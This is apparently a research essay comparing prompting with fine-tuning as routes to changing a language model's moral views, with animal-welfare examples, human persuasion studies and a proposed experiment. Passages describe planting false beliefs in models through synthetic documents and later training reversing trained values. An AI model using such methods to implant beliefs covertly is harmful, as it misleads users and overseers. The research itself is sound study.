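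We can't yet conclude that coding practice protects values, because the researchers did not put a model without the compassion documents through the same later training. The coding model may have lost some of its compassion but gained points by answering questions better. The helpfulness model's score on control questions, which test whether a model extends concern to things that can't plausibly feel, fell from 56% to 22%. This suggests that the training damaged its judgment more generally. The researchers acknowledge that the helpfulness dataset contains errors.

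Reinforcement learning lowered the score more, with less data. After 1,500 prompts, the score had fallen from 60.2% to 15.4% with helpfulness training and to 30.3% with coding. In their earlier paper, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same reward model but found that reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion. The prompts and settings of the two experiments differed too much to say why the results conflict.

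### Why later training undoes earlier training

Training on new text changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, and the usual training loss has no term that rewards keeping old answers.

A short calculation shows when this does harm. Let L_old measure how badly the model predicts the compassion documents, and L_new how badly it predicts the later examples. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how the loss would respond to a small increase in each weight. One step of training on the new examples, with step size η, changes the weights to θ − η∇L_new. For a small step, the effect on the old loss is approximately

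change in L_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The dot product in brackets is positive when similar changes to the weights reduce both losses, so the new training strengthens what the model learned before. When the product is zero, the new training doesn't affect the old learning. When it is negative, the new training raises the old loss and the model starts to forget.

The later examples don't have to mention animals to cause this. Thousands of brief replies that give users exactly what they asked for could teach a model to leave out any concern the user hasn't raised. Code has less in common with advice about horses, so gradients from training on code should interfere less. Seawell and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not measure the overlap inside their models. They also suggest that helpfulness training suppressed compassion rather than destroying it. If so, further training on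 animal welfare should restore it faster than the original training created it.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models also have a general pull towards whatever they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and explain it through data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, so training on several datasets is like compressing them together with limited capacity. The largest dataset gets priority because it contributes most to the total compressed size.

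Their theorem considers what happens when a small amount of new data disturbs this arrangement. The model's fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

F ∝ |D_i| × ΔKL_i

Here |D_i| is the amount of data in dataset i, ΔKL_i is how far the model's predictions move from that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. Ji's team compares this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as a set of documents about animals, a disturbance should move the model about 1,000 times as far from the animal documents as from the pretraining text.

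The researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning to test whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier version than forward to a later one. They trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The loss was lower when training went backwards, in all three models and on all three datasets, though sometimes only slightly, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different answers as targets, so the backward set may simply have been easier to predict.

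In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training did better at first, but after the reversal they did worse than models with less. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to roughly the behaviour learned in pretraining. The initial fall was faster in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

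If this holds for values, adding more documents about compassion would not by itself make compassion last. But the later data in this experiment directly opposed the earlier data, so the experiment is more like training a compassionate model to be callous than like ordinary instruction training. The theorem also treats the model as if it trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train in stages and may never return to the earlier text. And dataset size alone can't explain why 5,000 coding examples would do less harm than 5,000 helpfulness examples.

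A model that drifts back towards its pretraining wouldn't necessarily move away from Bentham's view either, since pretraining text gives that view some support. It might lose its newly learned habit of avoiding caged eggs and still agree with the view when asked.

### Ways to make a trained value last

Reinforcing a value in later training seems to help. The effects of Anthropic's constitutional training persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded similar conduct, whereas in experiments by Baines and colleagues, a motive was reversed when only 2% of the examples conflicted with it. The other studies they review had mixed results. OpenAI's researchers found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and another team found that constitutional midtraining helped less when models had to resist pressure or when later training conflicted with it.

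A developer could also filter the later examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji's theory to single training examples. It identifies the most dangerous examples as those with large gradients, where the target answer is far from what the aligned model would have said. Removing such examples makes sense when they would teach a model to be unsafe. For a canteen assistant, though, they might include every order in which a customer knowingly chose the cheapest eggs, and a developer who removed them would be deciding the moral question for the customer.

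Seawell and colleagues list several more ideas they have not tested. Developers could add animal-welfare cases to the helpfulness data, teach coding before helpfulness, mix some of the old documents into later training, or freeze some of the weights. Another option is grafting, which Nutter and colleagues used to transfer beliefs between versions of a model. Grafting adds the effect of the documents after the assistant's training is complete, so this training can't weaken it, though the next round of updates still could.

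### Turning a prompted change into a trained one

Context distillation trains a model to answer as if a particular text were in its prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method partly because a long prompt takes up space in the context window every time someone uses the model.

Fine-tuning on Bentham's footnote trains a model on his words, while context distillation trains it on the answers it gives to other questions after reading the footnote.

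The procedure starts with two copies of the same model, as *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) explains. One copy, the teacher, sees the footnote and a question. The other, the student, sees only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ′, to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′)) = Σ p(y | x, c; θ) × ln[p(y | x, c; θ) / p(y | x; θ′)]

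The sum runs over the possible answers y. Take the canteen question again, where the model said yes to dropping caged eggs 40% of the time, and 70% of the time with the footnote in its prompt. The student starts at 40%, so the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 0.184

| Student's probability of yes | Divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.184 |
| 0.55 | 0.047 |
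| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 |

Training pushes the student towards 70% and no further, because the divergence rises again beyond that point. If it succeeds, the training effect on this question is 30 percentage points, the same as the original context effect. Training only on the teacher's most likely answer, which is always yes, would instead push the student towards 100%.

Real answers are longer than one word, so the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for each successive token. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, point out that the usual method trains the student on text the teacher wrote, although the student must later continue from its own text. They add that a student that can't match the teacher exactly tends to spread its probability too widely. To address these problems, they had the student write the answers and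 the teacher score each token given the context. They also reversed the order of the two distributions in the divergence, so that the student concentrates on answers to which the teacher gives high probability.

In one test, a model wrote notes on how to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It solved 9.4% of puzzles without the notes and 48.4% with them in the prompt. With the notes removed, it solved 51.6% after ordinary distillation and 53.9% after the new method. The distilled models could do better than the prompted model because they had also practised on the puzzles. A moral question has no such score to improve, so a distilled model that condemned cages more often than the prompted model would have failed to copy it.

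The distilled change no longer depends on the prompt, but it is now exposed to later training like any other change to the weights.

### When the prompted answer was only compliance

Context distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's answers, regardless of why the teacher gave them. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), researchers have used it to train constitutions and personas into models. It would work just as well on the prompt that told a model to play an animal-rights campaigner, and the student would then play the campaigner for every user.

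In the earlier canteen example, only about 9 of the 30 points came from Bentham's reasons, but distillation would transfer all 30 to the weights.

Context distillation would remove the condition attached to the answer. A model that complies is in effect answering "yes, given that this user has shown me this text". The student never sees the text, so it learns to answer yes to everyone, including people who would reject the argument. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues trained a model to make a false claim when instructed to pretend. It dropped the claim when the instruction was absent, presumably because every training example had included that instruction. Context distillation removes the instruction during training, so the student has no such cue to learn.

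Distilling the effect into the weights would also rule out the controls that help separate persuasion from compliance, because they work by changing the prompt text that produces the effect. A developer who wants to distill only persuasion has to run these controls first.

Even then, the student learns only from the questions in its training set, while a teacher with the footnote in its prompt can apply Bentham's reasons to a new question, such as one about mousetraps. If all the training questions were about eggs and all the answers were yes or no, the student might learn a verdict on eggs and nothing about suffering. Training it on longer answers that explain the verdicts for many different animals would give it a better chance of learning the reasons too.

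## Which route is closer to how people change their moral views?

Each route only partly resembles how people change their moral views. A model with an argument in its prompt is like a reader who still has the text in front of them, since it can weigh the reasons as it answers and point to them afterwards. A model trained on the argument is more like that reader weeks later, when they no longer have the text but it still has some effect on them. How far either comparison holds depends on how moral arguments affect people, which researchers have measured unusually well for the ethics of eating meat.

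### What a class on meat ethics changes

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer disagreed about what their study, *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), would find. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected students who studied the arguments against eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had found earlier that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do, but report eating about as much of it.

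The study involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. This is close to Bentham's argument. These students discussed the article for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other groups studied an article by Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.

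The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Every student also received a $10 restaurant voucher. Among those who used it, there was no difference between the groups, with 10% in each choosing something without meat, but only a third of the vouchers were used.

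All the instructors who taught the meat groups were vegetarians, and more than half of the students had watched at least part of the film, so the instructors or the film could have caused the change. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used instructors with a range of diets and showed the film to only half of the groups. The table covers purchases of any size.

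| Students | Purchases with meat before the class | Purchases with meat after |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the courses | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| Reading and discussion | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Reading, film and discussion | 29.6% | 20.9% |

Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film had no detectable effect on this agreement. The purchase records are weaker evidence because they cover only 113 students who took the class. Without the film, the fall in meat purchases was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

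These changes may not last. The follow-up describes a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% of the students' purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. Some changes in factual belief seem to hold better, though they don't require people to change their eating habits. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later.

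When people change their moral views, the change outlasts the text that caused it but can fade later. Training is closer to this than prompting is, because the effect of a prompt ends when someone deletes the text. But a trained change fades only through further training, so answering a thousand requests for cheap lunches would not by itself weaken a model's concern for hens.

### Does it matter who makes the argument?

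Landes's team draws on a distinction that the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo made in 1986 between thinking carefully about an issue and relying on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Someone who relies on such cues should be easier to persuade when the speaker seems trustworthy.

In the first of three experiments, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in Britain everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote both selfish and altruistic advice, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to the philosopher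 was no more persuasive.

The second experiment let 490 people judge the adviser by its record. They first asked an AI system for help with other problems. It gave half the people useful replies and the rest nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Everyone then read either selfish or altruistic advice about one of the dilemmas. People rated the useless assistant much lower, but its advice still influenced their answers. Selfish and altruistic advice moved answers apart by about 24 points when the assistant had been useful and about 29 when it had been useless, a difference that was not significant.

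The meat classes gave a more mixed result. In the follow-up, students were more likely to condemn meat eating if their instructor had mentioned being vegetarian than if the instructor had admitted to eating meat. They were also more likely to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day (31% against 20%). But purchases of meat fell by a similar amount in both groups. The instructor's stated diet seems to have influenced what students said more than what they bought, although the samples were too small to rule out an effect on purchases.

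Prompted models are also sensitive to where a text comes from. In the tests of belief depth, a false account was more convincing as a search result than as a system prompt. It is less obvious how training could produce this sensitivity, since every training document goes through the same procedure.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that fine-tuning can teach a model to rely more on statements from reliable sources. They gave thousands of famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. The first stage included statements of who each alias was and questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which worked like the name of a source. Statements with the first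 string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first string said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

The second stage introduced new aliases and gave only the statements, with nothing to show which were accurate. When the researchers asked about the new people, the model's answers fitted the statements from the reliable source more often than the unreliable one. The difference was small, but it held up across 20 runs with different random strings. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size.

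The model could also trust a source too much. In another version, the reliable source was sometimes wrong and the unreliable one sometimes right. When these exceptions were rare, the model relied more on a wrong statement from the usually reliable source than on a correct one from the usually unreliable source, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong statement. Contrary to this account, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on statements from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable source. The researchers could not explain this result.

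Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in synthetic documents and found very little. Whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all made no difference to how strongly the model believed the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The two studies may be compatible, because Krasheninnikov's sources differed in reliability and the model needed to tell them apart to predict the answers. In Slocum's experiment, all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so the model had little to gain from distinguishing between sources.

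In one narrow respect, Krasheninnikov's model behaved more sensibly than the people who took advice from the useless assistant, because it made some use of the source's track record. But the tasks were very different, because the people with the laptop dilemma could judge the advice for themselves, while nobody can work out who "xyz" is just by thinking about it.

### Can anyone say what changed their mind?

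The primatologist Jane Goodall says that she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. People can often name a book or a conversation like this, though they may be wrong about its influence. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that people often seem to use moral reasoning afterwards to justify a conclusion they would have reached anyway. In the follow-up, the share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. One instructor reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A student swayed by that announcement might sincerely have credited Rachels's argument instead.

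A prompted model can quote the text that changed its answer, and a researcher can check its account by deleting the text and asking again. Researchers can't check a person's account this way, because a person can't unread a book. The model's account may still be wrong. For example, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model that described facts in its prompt as things it remembered.

Trained models are worse at identifying what they were taught. Slocum's team told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. Some models trained only on the synthetic documents could name the subject, but they named it about as often when asked which *true* information they had been trained on. They were apparently bringing up whatever the training had made prominent, with no record of having learned it or of whether it was false. When the researchers mixed in ordinary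 web pages and tagged the documents, the models could hardly identify the subject, though they still believed the claim.

A model trained on Bentham's footnote might therefore give his reasons for condemning battery cages without being able to say that the footnote had changed its answer. In this respect, a prompted model is more like a person who remembers reading Bentham, while a trained model is more like a person who picked up a view in childhood and later learned to defend it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on a constitution could also cite its reasons, but those reasons made almost no difference to how easily later training corrupted the models.

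### Do people act on their new views?

Only partly. In the follow-up, 35% of the larger purchases made by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 50% for the other students. Some students had agreed to eat no factory-farmed meat for at least the next month, or at most to eat it once a week. Meat still appeared in 32% of their larger purchases. (The receipts didn't show whether any of it came from outside factory farms, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that avoiding factory-farmed meat in a standard university cafeteria usually means avoiding meat altogether.)

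Both routes leave a gap between what models say and what they do. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, changes in models' stated views did not reliably match changes in their choices of tools. People show a similar gap, so a model that condemns factory farming and then orders caged eggs isn't unusual by human standards.

The two cases differ in direction, however. The students' opinions and purchases both moved towards avoiding meat, though purchases moved less. A few later examples reversed the conduct of the shipping clerk that Baines and colleagues trained, while it kept saying that it preferred rules to profit. If a student came out of the class condemning meat as before but buying twice as much of it, we'd suspect a cause other than weakness of will. Training on examples can produce that kind of split because it can change how a model handles one task without changing how it answers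 questions about its views.

### Do good reasons persuade people more than bad ones?

The last point of comparison, sensitivity to the quality of an argument, matters most for whether either route counts as persuasion. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues asked 663 people about a dilemma, recommended the selfish option, and asked again. They varied what followed the recommendation.

| After the recommendation | Example for the laptop | Average shift towards the selfish option |
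|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education or future upgrades | About 10 points |
| No reasons | A neutral description of the dilemma | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated | −7 points |

The averages in the paper imply the figure for good reasons. The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant, while absurd reasons pushed people the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the recommendation as long as nothing in it looked obviously wrong, which they call a "seems good enough" heuristic. In a separate experiment using a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification didn't make advice more persuasive.

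This doesn't quite show that good reasons have no effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points in people's final answers, so they could have missed a difference of 3 points. The description of the dilemma also repeated that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason for selling to him, so people may have learned nothing new from the "good reasons". Bentham's comparison between a grown horse and a month-old infant is less obvious and might have more effect on someone who has never come across it.

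A serious argument can also fail to move people in the direction it recommends. In the first meat study, students who read Singer's article on charity were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, or the article may have made them realize how much they would have to give up.

### The argument that training is not persuasion

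People's sensitivity to good reasons is therefore weaker than we might hope, but it isn't zero. There is an argument that ordinary fine-tuning lacks this sensitivity altogether:

1. Training a model on a text makes the text more probable, whether or not the argument in it is sound.
2. So the change in the model's views doesn't depend on the merit of the argument.
3. To be persuaded by an argument is to change one's view in a way that does depend on its merit.

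If all three claims are true, training a model on Bentham's footnote doesn't persuade it of anything, even if it condemns battery cages afterwards.

The first claim is close to a description of how training works. The loss measures only how badly a model predicts a text, not whether the text is true or its conclusion follows. Training lowers the loss on a muddled defence of battery cages as well as on Bentham's footnote about animal suffering.

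The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model's answers on a subject depend on more than how well it predicts a text about it. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, the training loss was essentially the same for statements from the reliable and unreliable sources, so the model had learned to predict both equally well. It still relied on one source more than the other when it answered questions.

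The researchers don't know exactly why. One possibility is that the model learned that one string means something like "is" and the other "isn't", but a 2024 summary of the paper, posted under the same title, notes that this alone doesn't explain why the meanings would change how the model learns from new statements. Another explanation uses the same idea as the account of forgetting, that two pieces of training reinforce each other when their gradients point in similar directions. In this explanation, the first stage made the gradients for reliable statements more like those for the questions and answers, so when the model later learned a new statement from the reliable source, the same weight changes would also have changed its answers.

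Slocum's results also count against the second claim. Training instilled false facts more easily when the model already found them plausible. Another test began with poor synthetic documents that contradicted the intended story, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claims more directly increased belief substantially, and much more than making the documents look more realistic did. So a model tends to believe a claim less after training on an incoherent case for it than after training on a coherent one.

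However, none of this amounts to sensitivity to merit. A claim can be plausible and consistent with everything around it but still be false, like the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane. A defender of the argument could therefore restate the second claim to say that training responds to merit only to the extent that merit correlates with what the model already expects.

People, too, judge an argument's premises by what they already believe. A reader who thinks fish feel nothing will not be persuaded by an argument that assumes they feel pain. But a reader can also check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, someone could accept Bentham's comparison between dogs and infants and still object that infants matter because of what they will become. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model has no opportunity to raise such an objection before its weights change.

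In one way, training does the opposite of what a careful reader does. As with the invented news items, training changes the weights more when the model finds a text surprising. If a capable model finds the conclusion of a fallacious argument surprising given the premises, training pushes it harder towards expecting that conclusion, whereas a careful reader would take the surprise as a sign that something had gone wrong.

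A larger training update toward a text's wording needn't produce a stronger belief, since training instilled Slocum's implausible facts less well even though they were more surprising. The experiments described here varied the claims, the sources and the consistency of the documents, but not whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which is the part of merit most important to the argument.

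The third claim is reasonable as a definition, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call changing their minds. By this standard, many of Landes's participants were not persuaded. The researchers acknowledge this when they distinguish deferring to advice from appreciating the reasons for it. The definition would also exclude much of moral upbringing. Children learn that hurting animals is wrong partly from repetition and other people's reactions, usually well before they can assess an argument for it.

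Ordinary fine-tuning on argument text is probably not persuasion in the strict sense, because the model doesn't change its view as a result of assessing the reasoning. But its effect still depends on what the text says, and it resembles other ways people come to hold moral views. A developer could add the missing step by having the model read each argument in its prompt and write an assessment, then training it only on the conclusions it accepts. Any sensitivity to the arguments' merit would then come from the prompted assessment.

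### The same objection to the prompt

That solution works only if models assess arguments well when they read them. A model that reads arguments in a prompt can assess them well, particularly if it reasons before answering, but it may not do so.

In the persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues, endorsements from admired people changed GPT-5's stated views almost as often as facts did, but they worked less well than facts on Claude Sonnet 4. An endorsement may be some evidence about a dilemma, but it doesn't explain why one side is right.

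A prompted model may also just be deferring to the user. It could then go along with a bad argument for buying caged eggs, or even with a single sentence saying they are fine. By the third claim in the argument above, the model would not have been persuaded in either case.

In one respect, the objection has less force against a prompt than against training. For prompts, it concerns how well existing models judge what they read, and a better model could be more discriminating without any change to how prompts work. The objection to ordinary fine-tuning is that the procedure gives the model no point at which to use that judgment.

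The human comparison also sets a lower standard than critics of prompting might assume. To do as well as Landes's participants, a model would only have to be less persuaded when the reasons were absurd. It would not have to be moved more by Bentham's reasons than by a bare recommendation. A model would fall short of people if it condemned caged eggs as often after reading that hens are enchanted princesses as after reading Bentham's footnote. But if it rejected the princess argument and responded equally to the footnote and a page of assertion, it would show roughly the pattern that people showed.

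### Is it good for a model to resemble people?

That low standard is a reason not to make models humanlike for its own sake. The students' pledges varied with the group they were in, and their stated views with what they knew about their instructor's diet. Landes's participants took advice from a system that had just produced nonsense. A model that reproduced these tendencies would be more humanlike but worse at moral reasoning.

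Some of the usual objections to people deferring on moral questions may not apply to models. Landes and colleagues review several, including that people who defer stop developing their own understanding or are not being true to themselves. These objections are mostly about what deference does to the person who defers, and it is unclear whether a model has anything comparable to lose. It matters more to users that the model gives good advice and can't be talked into giving bad advice.

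Human stubbornness has some value on that second point. After reading Rachels and discussing him for most of an hour, most of the students who had not already condemned factory-farmed meat still didn't condemn it. They may have failed to appreciate a good argument, but the same resistance would have protected them from a clever bad one. An assistant talks to many people, and some will try to argue it into something harmful. If it changed its view whenever it couldn't immediately answer an argument, the most persistent user would decide what it did. People often suspect that an argument is wrong before they can say why, and a model may sometimes need to act on a similar suspicion.

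Whether a model should act on a moral view more consistently than people do depends on whether the view is correct. A student who condemns meat and buys it anyway is failing by their own standard. But if an assistant had acquired a mistaken moral view, perfect consistency would spread the mistake to every order it placed. Likewise, the economics students' return to their old lunches was a loss if the class had taught them something true, but anyone who had trained a false moral view into a model might be relieved to see it wear off in the same way.

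## How could the two routes be compared fairly on the same arguments?

No published study appears to have put the same moral arguments through both routes and measured a model's values afterwards. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers argued a model out of its judgment on whether a normally forbidden act is permissible in a special case, asked for its judgment again, and then gave it a web research task to see whether its work had changed. That sequence is worth copying, but the study used only the prompt and just two moral scenarios. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning, but as ways to make a modern model write in the prose style of an earlier period. Examples in the prompt failed, while fine-tuning fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The study that gave Gemini the same documents by both routes used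 invented facts, not moral arguments.

### One set of arguments, four arms

Suppose the question is whether the law should forbid keeping hens in cages. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Make identical copies of one model, so that size and earlier training can't explain any difference.
2. Write 20 arguments for a ban, all of similar length.
3. Ask every test question many times in one fixed format, to learn how often the answers vary on their own.
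4. Give the arguments to different copies through the four arms in the table.
5. Repeat step 4 with control texts in place of the arguments.
6. Run the tests, give every copy the same later training on unrelated material, and run the tests again.

| Arm | Training before the test | Prompt at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | The arguments and the question |
| Argument text | Fine-tuning on the arguments and paraphrases of them | The question |
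| Description documents | Fine-tuning on articles reporting that the assistant supports a ban, without reasons | The question |
| Distillation | Fine-tuning to match the prompted copy's answers to practice questions | The question |

The distillation arm helps explain a gap between the first two arms. If the distilled copy keeps most of the prompted copy's change and the copy trained on the argument text changes little, then the weights can hold the change, and training on the text was a poor way to teach it.

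The comparison should use more than one kind of argument. Geng and colleagues told their persuading model either to rely on facts and research or to use "moral reframing", which means finding out what the other side already values and presenting the new view as consistent with it. A model might respond to facts by one route and to reframing by the other, so both routes need the same mix of arguments.

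### Controls for both routes

Every arm that uses text must include all four controls, because a control run on only one route can't correct the other route's results.

The *unrelated text* should also argue for something, such as a change in the currency. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on harmless persuasive text raised its score for trying to persuade users from 23 to 59 on conspiracy topics and from 59 to 72 on harmless opinions. The model also often took a definite side on such questions. A copy trained on arguments about hens might therefore endorse a ban more often because it had learned to take sides. A copy trained on arguments about currency would learn the same habit, so subtracting the effect of that training should remove the habit's contribution.

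The *bare assertion* repeats that cages are wrong, at the same length and in the same confident tone as the argument. A model that changes its answer may be reacting only to confident language, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Do language models have consistent moral views* points out.

The *weakened argument* keeps the conclusion and most of the vocabulary but breaks the reasoning, as in "Hens can suffer, and many cages are made of wire, so the law should forbid cages." People should first confirm that they find this version worse than the sound one. If the two versions then have the same effect through training but different effects in the prompt, the result would support the claim that ordinary fine-tuning is not persuasion.

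The *opposing argument* is an equally careful case for cages. Suppose approval of a ban starts at 30%, rises to 50% after the arguments for it, and falls to 24% after the arguments against it. Half the gap between 50% and 24%, 13 points, estimates how much the direction of the argument matters. If both texts raised approval, the model would be responding more to the subject than to what the texts said about it.

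### Five tests

The *stated view* is the model's answer to the question about a ban. The *choice* is which eggs the model orders when cage-free eggs cost more, and the researcher varies the price. The *distant cases* are subjects that none of the texts mention, such as mousetraps and live fish. In the *challenge*, an opponent raises both strong and weak objections, because a model that yields equally to both isn't weighing them.

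Comparing the routes after *later training* needs more care. If the researcher removes the arguments from the prompt afterwards, the prompt route loses by definition, so the prompted arm needs two measurements, one without the arguments and one with the same text put back.

### Why the amounts can't match

A prompted copy reads each argument once, while a trained copy may go through thousands of paraphrases several times. The researcher also chooses how far each training step moves the weights, a setting that has no counterpart in a prompt. Even two trained copies can be hard to match. In the animal-compassion study, one learned from about 27 times as many tokens as the other. The result of comparing one prompt with one training run therefore depends as much on the researcher's settings as on the routes.

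To plot a dose curve, which shows the effect at several amounts, the researcher might put 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 arguments in the prompt, and train separate copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents. The prompt curve will probably flatten early. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which used factual and safety questions, the first of three rounds of persuasion often changed the answer and later rounds added less. A curve can also bend for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, longer conversations helped slightly, but not with the smallest model, apparently because the models strayed from their roles as conversations went on.

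With both curves, the researcher can match the two routes by their effect, without deciding how many training documents equal one reading of an argument in the prompt. Suppose four arguments in the prompt and 3,000 training documents each raise stated approval by 14 points more than their controls. The researcher can then compare those two copies of the model on their choices, their answers about distant cases and their responses to challenge. This comparison shows which route changes more of the model's other answers for the same change in stated view.

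### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model approves of a ban in 30% of its answers before the experiment. The effect of the arguments is

effect = (approval after the arguments − approval before) − (approval after unrelated text − approval before)

| Route and time of test | After the arguments | After unrelated text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, at once | 62% | 34% | 32 − 4 = 28 points |
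| Training, at once | 50% | 36% | 20 − 6 = 14 points |
| Prompt, after later training, text removed | 33% | 33% | 3 − 3 = 0 points |
| Training, after later training | 42% | 35% | 12 − 5 = 7 points |
| Prompt, after later training, text put back | 58% | 37% | 28 − 7 = 21 points |

At first, the prompt has twice the effect of training. After later training, the trained copy keeps 7 points of the effect and the prompted copy keeps none, but putting the arguments back in the prompt brings its effect to 21 points. A company that can add the arguments to every prompt should therefore compare 21 points with 7, while someone who wants a view to last without repeating the arguments should compare 0 with 7.

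The subtraction also matters because without it the trained copy seems to have kept 12 points, even though 5 of those followed training on any argumentative text.

A 7-point effect is easy to mistake for chance. With 100 answers in each group, its standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 points, about as large as the effect itself. With 1,000 answers in each group it falls to 2.2 points. Asking one trained copy more often doesn't show how a second copy would have turned out, however, so each training arm needs several copies.

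### A model that has not read the reformers

This design has a weakness with modern models, because the experiment mostly repeats arguments that were already in their training data. A period-trained model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, avoids much of this problem. If the cutoff is 1913, the training data may include Bentham's footnote but won't include Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), unless later text got in by mistake. The researcher could then compare an argument from the training data with a new one on the same subject.

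We also know what people came to think after the model's cutoff, so we can compare the arguments that change the model's views with those that people later found persuasive.

The topic needs to be chosen carefully. Battery cages became common only after 1913, so the text would have to describe them, and a further control should give the description without the argument to separate the effect of new facts from that of new reasons. For women's suffrage, Parliament's records supply dated speeches on both sides, but the main arguments were already familiar by 1913. It can also be hard to tell from the later record when opinion changed. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) classes 74% of the parliamentary material on suffrage as favourable and 19% as opposed, yet the legislation took decades to pass, so a researcher who used the law to date the change would place it too late.

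Description documents would also work differently for a model trained only on text up to 1913. Its training data would not mention AI assistants, so an article reporting that assistants support a ban would first have to explain what they are. But the data would also lack the later decades of stories about dangerous machines, which could otherwise shape the model's response.

### What exists, and how its makers trained it

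Qiu, Zhang and colleagues released "historical" models for each century from the 13th to the 21st (*ProgressGym*, 2024). *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs. Two later models are talkie, trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026), and TypewriterLM, trained on text from 1700 to 1913 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

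| Model | Main training | Weights | Training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym | Llama 3, a modern model, trained further on text from one century | 8 or 70 billion | About 3,000 modern questions and answers chosen as timeless and value-neutral |
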